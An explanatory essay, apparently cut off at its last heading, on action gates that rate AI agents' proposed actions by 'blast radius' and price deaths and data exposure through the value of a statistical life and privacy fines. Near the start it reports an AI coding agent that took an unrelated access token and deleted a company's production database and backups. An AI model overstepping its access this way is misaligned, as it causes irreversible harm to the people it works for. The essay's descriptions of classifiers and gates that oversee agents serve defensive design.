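# Converting harms to people and data into money for a single blast-radius scale

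## What a blast-radius scale is for

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions toward a goal with little human direction at each step. It may edit files, send messages or make payments, and some of these actions can do serious damage. The blast radius of an action is the harm it could do if it goes wrong, estimated before it runs. A blast-radius scale rates actions by that harm so that software can hold back the worst ones. But the harm may consist of deaths, exposed records or lost money, which people do not normally measure together. One proposal is to convert them all into money and add them up, while another is to set a limit on each kind of harm without adding them together.

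A deletion in April 2026 shows why anyone would want such an estimate. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system kept for testing) when it hit a credential mismatch. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

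The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). On the Monday, Crane confirmed that the lost data was back.

The size of that harm depends on whether one counts missing bookings, hours of outage, days of repair work or stranded customers. No safeguard had tried to estimate it beforehand. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the error it described is a wrong estimate of blast radius. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, says more generally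 that agents have no real sense of blast radius and often cannot tell a production system from a test one.

Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay it already applied to dashboard deletions to the route the agent had used. Where an undo is available, it is better than any estimate of the harm, because it reduces the harm itself. But nobody can reverse a death or recall a medical record once a stranger has copied it, so actions that could cause such harms have to be checked before they are taken.

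### The action gate

Agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as to write a row, send a message or pay an invoice. The operator can therefore check each proposed action with an action gate, which is software that allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends building safeguards for higher-risk actions into the system itself instead of relying on written instructions to the agent. PocketOS had relied partly on written instructions against destructive commands.

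Gates of this kind are already widely used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, reviews the tool calls of the company's coding agent. Anthropic compared the gate with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the gate blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Still, their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, because a gate that sends people too many actions to review tires them.

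Anthropic's gate judges actions by classification. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built one that calculates a blast radius. Their system, GuardedAct, repairs faults in applications made of many small interdependent services. It tries each proposed repair in a simulated copy and looks at every service within three dependency steps of the target. For each one it multiplies the service's weight in traffic by the fraction of simulated time in which the service ran badly. The sum is the blast radius, B. GuardedAct then works out how safely it could reverse the repair:

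rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ largest B among the current candidates) × (1 − reversibility)

Actions that score 0.6 or more run automatically, and the rest go to a person. The researchers gave restarts a reversibility of 0.10, so a restart whose blast radius is half the largest on the list scores 0.55 and waits for approval. They gave configuration rollbacks 0.90, so a rollback with the same blast radius scores 0.95 and runs. Over 500 trials, repairs damaged 5.2% of healthy services, compared with 25.6% when a language model acted directly, but people had to review 35% of actions.

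GuardedAct can add up its harms because they are all degraded traffic. It also measures each repair against the others on the list, so a restart with a moderate blast radius can pass if another option is much worse, but fail if it is the worst option. This approach may be enough for choosing among repairs, but it sets no fixed limit on damage and doesn't help when an agent can hurt people in more than one way.

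### Three proposals from a hospital agent

Suppose a hospital group runs an agent across its billing, records and patient-messaging systems. The group, the agent and all the figures are invented. One morning the agent proposes three actions:

- **A:** write off $60,000 of unpaid invoices.
- **B:** send 20,000 patient records to an outside vendor, with a 1% chance that the whole batch is exposed.
- **C:** change a medication reminder for 4,000 patients, adding a one-in-a-million risk of death for each.

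Some hospitals would never give an agent this much reach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Proposals B and C are sensitive and not low-risk. A hospital that gives its agent this much reach anyway needs a gate that can handle all three proposals.

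A harm dimension is one kind of harm measured in its own unit. The hospital has three: deaths, exposed records and dollars lost. A harm vector lists an action's estimated harms, with a separate entry for each dimension. Each row of the table is one harm vector.

| Proposed action | Expected deaths | Expected exposed records | Expected dollars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: write off invoices | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |
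| B: send records to vendor | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| C: change reminder | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The 200 in row B is 1% of 20,000. The 0.004 in row C is 4,000 patients times one in a million, or about one death for every 250 changes of this size. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the same arithmetic in general form, with expected harm in one dimension roughly equal to the probability of a harmful action times its severity times the exposure it can reach. The paper uses "blast radius" only for exposure, meaning the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. By that definition, row B has a blast radius of 20,000 records, however small the chance of a leak.

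### Expected loss and tail loss

Each entry in the table is an expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. For B, the expected loss is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 20,000 = 200 records.

A clumsy email that is certain to expose exactly 200 records has the same expected loss as B, but few hospital managers would regard the two as equal. They differ in tail loss, the loss in the rare worst cases, which an average can hide. One common measure of tail loss is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1% of outcomes, the average is 200 records for the email and 20,000 for B. Over the worst 5%, B's average falls to 4,000, because only a fifth of those outcomes involve a leak. A CVaR figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of the tail it covers.

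Row C leaves out more information, because its 4,000 risks may be independent or share a cause. If they are independent, there is about a 0.4% chance of at least one death and around a 1-in-125,000 chance of two or more. But suppose, for example, that there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the new reminder gives everyone the wrong time for their dose, and that this fault would kill one patient in a hundred. Each patient still faces a one-in-a-million risk and the expected loss is still 0.004 deaths, but the bad case is now 40 deaths. Software that changes something for thousands of people at once is a likely source of shared-cause risks, and a harm vector built only from averages cannot distinguish them from independent ones.

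Small risks also accumulate when an action is repeated. If the agent sent a new batch like B every week, each with its own 1% risk, the chance of at least one exposure in a year would be 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. A gate that checked each batch separately would calculate the same 1% risk every time. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) instead gives an agent's whole sequence of steps one shared budget. For each step, the method samples possible outcomes, averages the costliest, and checks whether that average fits within the remaining budget, so risky early steps leave less for later ones.

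### Pricing everything, or limiting each harm

The gate has to turn each harm vector into a single answer (allow, block or ask), whatever the hospital includes in the vector. Two actions can be ranked without a theory if one is at least as bad as the other in every column. Here, however, each of the three proposals is the worst in one column and harmless in the other two. Allowing A and blocking B therefore implies a trade-off between dollars and records, even if no one at the hospital wrote it down. If the gate sends all three proposals to a manager, the manager has to make the same comparison.

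Grading harms on a single scale is enough to sort them but not to add them up. Anthropic had a model rate harm from 0 to 10 in past sessions that its safety system had flagged. Leaking a company's entire source code stood at 10, deleting rows from a production database at 7, and overwriting a scratch file at 0. Nothing about this scale makes two harms at 5 equal to one at 10. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents' actions, goes further and merges scores on several risk dimensions into one "gamma score". Merging scores this way sets how much of one harm equals a given amount of another, and people can make that choice without noticing. *AURA-Eval* (2026) rates factors such as the harm's intensity, scale and reversibility separately, which keeps the choice visible but doesn't settle how to weigh one harm against another.

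Pricing brings the choice into the open. An exchange rate is the money assigned to one unit of a harm, such as dollars per exposed record. The hospital multiplies each entry in the vector by its exchange rate and adds the results to get a money score:

money score = (expected deaths × dollars per death) + (expected exposed records × dollars per record) + expected dollars lost

The cap is the largest money score the hospital allows, for one action or in total over a period. For deaths, the usual conversion rate is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from how much money people trade for small changes in their own risk of dying. The method is appealing because it can express every kind of harm in a single figure and makes a running total possible.

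*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a gate that prices each action in advance and runs it only if the remaining reserve covers the price. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) calculate an insurance premium from the expected loss plus a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, so a price can account for rare, severe losses. But these designs price the loss a customer could claim under a contract, which is narrower than harm. A patient's death would count only to the extent that the policy paid for it.

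The alternative is to keep the columns separate. A separate limit sets a maximum for one harm dimension in its own unit, such as expected exposed records per month. A veto is stricter, since it blocks an action for one harm alone, whatever the action's other merits. A hospital could also rank its harms in lexicographic order, so that money counts only between actions that tie on deaths and records. Current practice already tends toward separate rules. IMDA describes, among other arrangements, an agent that must ask a person before it deletes a database or makes a payment above a set amount. Anthropic's gate has a category of "hard denies" that it is designed never to approve, including sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves.

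With separate limits, the hospital doesn't have to put a dollar value on a death. But each limit checks only one kind of harm, so an action just under the limits on deaths, records and dollars would pass. A money score would add the three harms and might stop it. The hospital cannot calculate that score yet because, although the $60,000 in row A is already in dollars, the 0.004 deaths and the 200 records still need exchange rates.

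## Pricing deaths and injuries with the value of a statistical life

The hospital is missing two exchange rates, and the one for deaths is easier to find because governments have priced small risks of death for decades. A transport department deciding whether to build a crash barrier, for example, has to compare the barrier's cost with the deaths it would prevent. It converts those deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL).

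### From small payments to one expected death

Imagine 100,000 people who each have a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from some hazard this year. On average one of them will die, though nobody knows which. Suppose each would pay $142 to remove the risk. Together they would pay 100,000 × $142, or $14.2 million, and their money would prevent one expected death. The VSL for this group is therefore $14.2 million. Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes gives the same answer:

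VSL = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $142 ÷ 0.00001 = $14,200,000

The value of a statistical life is based on what people decide a very small gain in safety is worth, not on a price they put on a life. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), the US Department of Transportation acknowledged that the name often causes misunderstanding but kept it because researchers already used it.

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a prevented death at the earnings the victim would have lost. By that measure, preventing a retired patient's death is worth almost nothing, even though few people value their relatives mainly for their earnings. Asking what people would pay for safety avoids this problem, but their answers depend on how much money they have.

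A simple model makes the dependence clear. Suppose a person with wealth w has a probability p of dying this year, gets satisfaction u(w) from that wealth if alive, and gets none if dead. The amount this person would pay per unit of risk removed is:

VSL = u(w) ÷ [(1 − p) × u′(w)]

Here u′(w) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. The top of the fraction is what the person would lose by dying, and the bottom is what a dollar is worth to them, allowing for the chance that they won't be alive to spend it. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, so the VSL rises with wealth. It also rises with p, since someone likely to die anyway has less reason to keep their money.

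### Wage studies and surveys

A 1-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of death isn't sold by itself, so economists infer what people would pay for one from other choices. The most widely cited evidence comes from hedonic wage studies, which estimate how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs than for safer ones that are otherwise similar. If a job pays an extra $1,000 a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, the implied VSL is $10 million.

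Jobs that differ in risk usually differ in other ways too. If dangerous work is also dirty and exhausting, a study that doesn't control for those conditions will attribute the whole wage premium to the risk of death and overestimate the VSL. If people in dangerous jobs have few alternatives, they may accept the danger for very little extra pay, and the estimate will be too low. Workers may also misjudge their risks. Some newer studies follow the same people as they change jobs, which at least removes differences in taste between workers.

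The choice of studies also affects the result. In 2013 the Department of Transportation, on the advice of a panel of economists, decided to use only recent wage studies based on a complete national count of deaths at work. It found 15 and kept nine, whose estimates ran from $7.2 million to $12.8 million in 2012 dollars and averaged $9.14 million. The ones it dropped included estimates of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, which it considered implausibly high. Including those two would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. There were reasons to distrust them, but judging an estimate implausible requires some prior idea of the right value.

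Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can describe a risk exactly and vary nothing else. But respondents spend no real money, and their answers often don't rise in proportion to the risk. A person who would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay about $284 to remove one twice as large. If they would pay only $170, the VSL is $14.2 million by the first answer and $8.5 million by the second. Purchases of safety equipment involve real money but are also hard to interpret. Someone who buys a $40 bicycle helmet might have been willing to pay $200, and might have chosen it partly for its looks.

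Whichever method they use, analysts then apply the result to people who weren't studied. Many hospital patients, for example, are too ill to work, and the evidence doesn't establish that a seriously ill patient would trade money for safety at the same rate as a healthy worker such as a roofer.

### The official US figure and the price of action C

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page it keeps up to date.

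| Base year | VSL ($ million) | Base year | VSL ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 9.1 | 2019 | 10.9 |
| 2013 | 9.2 | 2020 | 11.6 |
| 2014 | 9.4 | 2021 | 11.8 |
| 2015 | 9.6 | 2022 | 12.5 |
| 2016 | 9.9 | 2023 | 13.2 |
| 2017 | 10.2 | 2024 | 13.7 |
| 2018 | 10.5 | 2025 | 14.2 |

The department updates the figure with a formula:

new VSL = old VSL × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new real income ÷ old real income)^ε

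The exponent ε is the income elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. The department sets it at 1. Between 2012 and 2015, prices rose by 3.23% and real incomes by 1.79%, so $9.14 million became 9.14 × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or about $9.6 million. The whole 56% rise since 2012 comes from this formula. The VSL is still based on the same nine studies, whose results are in dollars of 1997 to 2003.

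With this figure the hospital can price the 0.004 expected deaths from action C, the change to a medication reminder for 4,000 patients:

0.004 × $14,200,000 = $56,800

That is $14.20 for each patient, and slightly less than the $60,000 that the hospital would lose by writing off the invoices in action A. But which action costs more depends on the VSL the hospital picks. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2015 was $9.6 million, and it told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.4 million and $13.4 million. If the same proportions hold today, C costs between about $32,000 and $79,000, a range that includes A's $60,000.

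An error in the estimated risk could matter even more. If the true risk from the new reminder is one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, C costs $568,000 rather than $56,800. A hospital can look up an official VSL, but no government publishes the risk of death from a change to the hospital's reminder software. Somebody has to estimate that risk before the gate can price the change, and a figure as precise as $56,800 can make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

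The department also warned that its values do not mark a line between justified and unjustified actions. Officials can use them only to judge how confident to be that a measure does more good than harm. An action gate with a cap does draw such a line, and two actions priced a few dollars apart can fall on opposite sides of it. The hospital may have good reasons for wanting a firm rule, but it cannot claim to have derived one from the VSL.

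### Nonfatal injuries

Row C counts only deaths, although a wrong medication reminder is more likely to make a patient ill than to kill them. To price injuries, the Department of Transportation multiplies the VSL by a fraction that depends on severity. The fractions come from ratings of how much an injury reduces the quality of a person's remaining life, because researchers lack direct estimates of what people would pay to avoid each kind. Applied to the 2025 figure, they give these prices:

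| Severity | Fraction of VSL | Price per injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14,200,000 |

An analyst uses one fraction for each injured person, based on that person's worst injury. The scale is meant for accidents, so a hospital would have to decide for itself whether, say, a bad drug reaction counts as moderate or serious, and choosing serious more than doubles the price.

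Suppose the new reminder also gave each patient a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious injury. Among 4,000 patients, that is 0.4 expected injuries, priced at $596,400 in total, which is more than ten times the price of the deaths. A hospital that recorded only deaths would miss most of the harm. The department asks its analysts to report injuries and deaths separately as well as in total, because the two sets of values come from different methods. The hospital could do the same by giving injuries their own entry in the harm vector and reporting that entry alongside the total.

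### Income and values in other countries

Other official values are lower than the American one. The OECD's guidance, *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, gives average base values of about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in OECD and high-income countries. Governments are supposed to adjust these values to their own circumstances. At the base values, action C would cost about $4,000 in a poorer country and $28,000 to $34,000 in a richer one.

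Income may be the main reason for the gap, and economists disagree about how strongly it affects the VSL. The Department of Transportation lists income elasticity estimates of 0.5 to 0.6, 1.44, and 1.5 to 1.6, and it chose 1 as a compromise. The choice has a large effect when an analyst uses a rich country's VSL to estimate a poor country's. If the American VSL is $14.2 million, a country with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of $4 million at an elasticity of 0.55, $1.4 million at 1, and about $500,000 at 1.44. Direct evidence could narrow this range, but *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) points out that researchers know less about what people with lower incomes would pay.

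These differences would matter to a hospital group that worked in several countries. If it used the OECD's values and the same cap everywhere, its agent could impose at least seven times as much risk of death on patients in the poorer countries before the gate stopped it. A single value for all patients is easier to defend for action C, because the hospital chooses whether to put patients at risk. The department already uses one nationwide value for its own analyses, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. There is a respectable argument for low local values, but it applies when the people who benefit from a safety measure also pay for it. In that case, a government that uses an American VSL in a poor country may force people to buy safety with money they would rather spend on food.

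### Where the figure stops applying

The VSL describes how people trade money for small changes in risk, and it does not apply to large ones. A VSL of $14.2 million implies that a person would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and $1.42 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk, but hardly anyone has $1.42 million to spend. The Department of Transportation therefore advises against using a constant VSL once the payment would take up a substantial part of a person's annual income. The calculation makes no sense for certain death, since no payment would compensate someone who will not be alive to receive it.

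A small average can hide a large risk to one person. Suppose the hospital's records show that one of the 4,000 patients has a drug allergy, and the new reminder gives this patient a 1-in-250 chance of dying but adds no risk for anyone else. The expected deaths are still 0.004 and the price is still $56,800, but the hospital now knows who is in danger and could prevent the harm with a phone call. Wage studies don't measure the value of saving a particular, known person. To catch such cases, the gate needs the largest risk to any one patient as well as the total.

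The studies and the ward also differ in consent. A roofer who takes dangerous work for higher pay has agreed to the exchange and keeps the money. The 4,000 patients haven't agreed to anything, and they get none of any money the new reminder saves the hospital. Some philosophers would reject any price for such a risk. Even for someone who accepts pricing in principle, it matters that the $56,800 is an entry in the hospital's own software and that no patient receives it.

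Economists define the VSL by what people would pay to become safer, but action C makes patients less safe, so the relevant amount is what the patients would demand to accept the risk. Income limits what a person can pay but not what they can demand. In theory the two amounts are nearly equal for a risk as small as one in a million. In surveys, however, people commonly ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so $56,800 may be too low even as an estimate of what these patients would accept.

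The VSL and the injury fractions don't cover some harms to people. A hospital agent could tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis by automatic message before the doctor has called. It could repeatedly schedule patients from one ethnic group last, or enter a wrong date that keeps a psychiatric patient detained for another week. Distress, discrimination and loss of liberty can all be serious without any physical injury. The severity scale includes none of them, so a hospital that used only the VSL and the injury fractions would price them at zero.

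### A doubled value for children

Two decisions by American regulators in 2026 show how much these values depend on who sets them. In one, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, withdrew its 2024 guidance in February and went back to a single value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). The guidance had told analysts to test their results with a value of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult VSL.

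The case for doubling the value of a statistical life for children rested on a few surveys, some of them of parents, which suggested that people value children's safety more than adults'. The Commission now considers this evidence too weak. The report behind the guidance relied on four studies, two of them from outside the United States, and some of the differences they found between children and adults were not statistically significant. The studies covered deaths from illnesses such as cancer, not from faulty products. A co-author of the report had told the Commission that the size of the difference was uncertain. Commenters also objected that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday.

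The Commission also worried that a higher value would appear to inflate the benefits of rules the agency already wanted. It argued that regulators who want to prioritize children can say so openly, without changing the arithmetic. That is a sensible rule for a hospital too. If all 4,000 patients in action C were children, the $26 million value would raise its price from $56,800 to $104,000, and a manager who wanted to block the change could choose the higher value for that reason. But a uniform value is also a judgement, because weak evidence that people value children's safety twice as highly as adults' doesn't show that they value the two equally.

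### Health benefits without a price

The other decision removed a price completely. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on emissions from new gas turbines, which produce nitrogen oxides. These gases help form ozone and PM2.5, fine particles that can cause premature death. For decades the agency had estimated and priced the deaths and illnesses its rules would prevent. It announced in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing PM2.5 and ozone. It would keep reporting emissions in tons until it had enough confidence in its models.

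The agency's reason was that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". Many of them used an average benefit for cutting each ton of pollution, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. The agency also considered the effects of pollution more uncertain now that the air is cleaner.

The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), which covers a stricter version of the same rule, lends this complaint some support. The agency said it had not had time to model air quality. It had no benefit-per-ton estimate for turbines, so it used the one for industrial boilers. It then estimated the health benefits at $195 million or $674 million, depending on which medical studies it used, against $166 million in costs to industry. After it also subtracted the harm from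 extra ammonia and carbon dioxide, the rule came out either $58.7 million worse than doing nothing or $340 million better. The choice of medical studies could therefore decide whether the rule looked worthwhile, but the 2024 analysis reported both results, so readers could judge how fragile the conclusion was.

The 2026 analysis gives readers less information. It reports a net saving to industry of $33.8 million to $87.0 million at a 3% discount rate, but reports the effect on health only as tons of nitrogen oxides. Those emissions rise by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 and fall by 15 to 296 tons in 2032. The 2024 estimates imply about $23,000 or $81,000 of harm per ton in 2027, so the extra pollution that year would have counted as roughly $1 million to $7 million of harm, and the reductions in later years would have counted as a benefit. Neither affects the total because the analysis doesn't price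 the emissions. It doesn't estimate deaths either, so readers cannot weigh the health effects by number of deaths.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, replied for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Both had helped to build the methods they were defending, Hubbell as leader of the EPA team that wrote its benefits software and Krupnick as a member of the transport department's panel on the VSL. They pointed out that scientific review bodies had repeatedly supported the EPA's approach, and that the agency had long published ranges and sensitivity tests with its main estimates. They also defended the VSL, citing an OECD review of 277 studies from 49 countries. They argued that if analysts don't value deaths, nobody can compare those deaths with the costs of a rule, and the analysis will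 favour rules that are too weak.

Their most persuasive point is that costs are uncertain too. The 2026 analysis supports this. The EPA lacked data on the cost of the controls that smaller turbines would probably use, so it substituted the cost of a different technology. It acknowledged that the result was probably too high but still reported it in dollars. If a rough estimate is good enough for the costs of a rule, uncertainty alone cannot justify leaving out the benefits.

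An EPA spokesperson told Axios, in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, that declining to put a money value on health effects is not the same as ignoring them. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under George W. Bush, said that in recent years the agency had used the money figures mostly to win support for its rules, not to decide on them. He did not expect the change to alter any rule. But including health effects can turn a net saving into a net loss. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Resources for the Future, November 2026) estimates that the health benefits lost by repealing greenhouse gas standards for power plants are worth more than double the savings the EPA estimated. That result relies on the same kind of modelling that the agency now distrusts.

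The spokesperson's distinction holds for an official who reads the whole analysis and can give weight to a harm that has no dollar figure, but not for an action gate that adds up prices and compares the sum with a cap. There, a missing price has the same effect as a price of zero. The EPA itself made this point in 2024 about its estimates of climate damage, in which every omitted effect implicitly had a value of zero.

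The hospital can guard against this by having its software treat a harm without a price as unknown. If an action could cause such a harm, the gate would send the action to a person, however low its money score. For now that includes action B, which sends 20,000 patient records to an outside vendor, because the hospital has no price for an exposed record. If the gate only added up the prices it had, action B would score $0 and pass under any cap.

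## Pricing data exposure from fines and court awards

Transport departments publish a price for a death, but no government publishes one for an exposed medical record. The nearest official figures are the fines regulators impose on organisations that fail to protect personal data, and the compensation courts order some of them to pay the people affected. The hospital could divide one of these amounts by the number of people involved and use the result as its exchange rate. Action B, which is expected to expose 200 records, would then cost 200 times that rate.

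The division is easy, but the result depends heavily on which penalty the hospital picks. Recent cases and statutes give figures from about ten cents to $5,000 per person.

### How European regulators calculate a fine

In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 83 General conditions for imposing administrative fines* requires every fine to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It sets maximum fines but no minimum. For poor security, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of the organisation's annual turnover, whichever is higher. For more fundamental violations, such as using data without a legal basis, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher.

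The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) set out five steps:

1. Identify the conduct to punish, and decide whether several infringements count as one.
2. Choose a starting amount: up to 10% of the maximum for an infringement of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium and 20% to 100% for high. Reduce it, if appropriate, for an organisation with a smaller turnover.
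3. Raise or lower the amount for circumstances such as past infringements, cooperation and efforts to limit the damage.
4. Check the result against the legal maximum.
5. Ask whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if not.

One of the EDPB's worked examples is close to action B. Hospital staff who moved to a new department could still open patient files in their old one. At least 20,000 of the hospital's 95,000 files were open to the wrong people, and the hospital found that staff had used this access at least 16 times. The EDPB rates the infringement as medium. If the €10 million maximum applies, the starting amount is €1 million to €2 million, or €50 to €100 for each of the 20,000 files. At that rate, action B would cost €10,000 to €20,000.

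The price per record depends on the choice of 20,000 as the divisor. Dividing by the 16 known instances gives €62,500 to €125,000 each, and dividing by all 95,000 files, which the EDPB also considered potentially at risk, gives about €11 to €21. The hospital has to count records the same way when it derives a price and when it applies one. Action B carries a 1% risk of exposing the whole batch, whether or not anyone reads it, so 20,000 is the right divisor here.

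The hospital's turnover can change the price even more. The table applies the EDPB's suggested reductions to the same 20,000 files.

| Annual turnover | Share of starting amount kept | Starting fine | Per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2%–0.4% | €2,000–€8,000 | €0.10–€0.40 |
| €2–10 million | 0.3%–2% | €3,000–€40,000 | €0.15–€2 |
| €10–50 million | 1.5%–10% | €15,000–€200,000 | €0.75–€10 |
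| €50–100 million | 8%–20% | €80,000–€400,000 | €4–€20 |
| €100–250 million | 15%–50% | €150,000–€1 million | €7.50–€50 |
| €250–500 million | 40%–100% | €400,000–€2 million | €20–€100 |
| €1 billion | 100% of a higher amount | €2–4 million | €100–€200 |

A hospital with 95,000 patient files would not be in the top rows, but a clinic or software vendor holding the same files might be. Regulators don't have to make these reductions. The turnover step doesn't apply to public hospitals, and each member state decides whether its regulator can fine public bodies.

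The EDPB warns regulators not to treat the starting amounts in its fining guidelines as "price tags". It also cites settled case law that such guidance need not let a company calculate its fine in advance. A hospital that turns the guidelines into a price per record is therefore using them in a way the EDPB expressly ruled out.

### American penalty tiers

The American rules look more like a price list. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, sets penalties per violation, which rise with the level of fault. These are the amounts in HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), published by the Department of Health and Human Services in January:

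| Level of fault | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Cap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, despite reasonable care | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

The White House budget office has since cancelled the 2026 inflation increases, according to Verisk's *the office of management and budget cancels cmps inflation adjustments for 2026*, so these amounts still stand.

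If a regulator counted each of the 20,000 records in action B as one violation, the penalty at the lowest minimum would be 20,000 × $145, or $2.9 million. The yearly cap would reduce this to $2,190,294, or about $110 a record. For uncorrected wilful neglect, the penalty would start at $1.46 billion, and the cap would reduce it to the same amount. All four tiers therefore give the same price per record, even though their minimums differ by a factor of 500. If the batch held a million records, the price would fall to $2.19 a record, because exposing more patients adds nothing to the penalty once it reaches the cap. A regulator can impose a larger total penalty only by finding violations of several different provisions or in more than one year.

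The actual caps may be lower. In 2019 HHS said it would lower the yearly maximum for every tier except uncorrected wilful neglect (AHA, *HHS reduces maximum penalties for HIPAA violations*). The lowest tier's cap fell to $25,000. With the same inflation adjustment as the other amounts, that is about $36,500 today, or $1.83 for each record in action B.

### Two fines, worked through

In June 2026 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang, the country's largest online retailer, a record 624.7 billion won, or about $409 million. The regulator found that a breach had exposed the names, phone numbers and delivery details of about 37.5 million users. Prokerala's *Coupang fined record $410 million over huge data breach, unauthorised data collection* (2026) reports that 423.6 billion won of the fine was for the breach and 201.1 billion was for other violations, including collecting records of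 users' online activity without permission. The breach portion comes to about 11,300 won, or $7.40, per affected user. Using the whole fine would overstate this at about $10.90.

Even that figure depends on a disputed count. Hürriyet Daily News' *S Korea hits Coupang with record fine over e-commerce data leak* reports that Coupang puts the count at only 3,000 customer records and has signalled that it will go to court. If Coupang's count is right and the fine stands, the price is about $92,000 a record.

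Three months later the French regulator, CNIL, fined a private hospital in the Loire €500,000. An attacker had used a single account to reach the data of 524,867 patients, including some health data, and of 202,246 people they had named as trusted contacts. CNIL criticised the hospital for weak login checks, for giving one account access to every patient, and for failing to notice the attacker for several days (*Health data breach*, 2026). The fine was €0.69 a person, or roughly $0.80. Coupang paid about nine times as much per person for delivery details as the hospital did for a breach that included health data.

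Other fines in 2026 were also low per person. CNIL fined two French telecoms companies a total of €42 million over a breach of 24 million subscriber contracts, some of which included bank details (CNIL, *Data breach*, 2026). The Italian regulator fined the phone company Wind Tre €1.7 million (EDPB, *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures*). The smallest fine per person was in Sweden, where the regulator fined the company Miljödata SEK 1.8 million after intruders spent three days inside its systems (Rijo, *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings*, 2026).

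| Organisation fined | Fine for the breach | People affected | Fine per person | Action B at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupang | 423.6 billion won | 37.5 million | $7.40 | $1,480 |
| Wind Tre | €1.7 million | 365,000 | €4.70 | €930 |
| Free and Free Mobile | €42 million | 24 million contracts | €1.75 | €350 |
| Loire hospital | €500,000 | 727,113 | €0.69 | €138 |
| Miljödata | 1.8 million kronor | 2.2 million | 0.82 kronor | 164 kronor |

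All of these are far below the €50 to €100 per file in the EDPB's hospital example. The main reason is probably that fines don't rise in proportion to the number of people affected, so the largest breaches give the lowest prices per person. A hospital that takes its exchange rate from fines in the news will mostly be using very large breaches to price its own much smaller ones.

### Why a fine is a poor measure of harm

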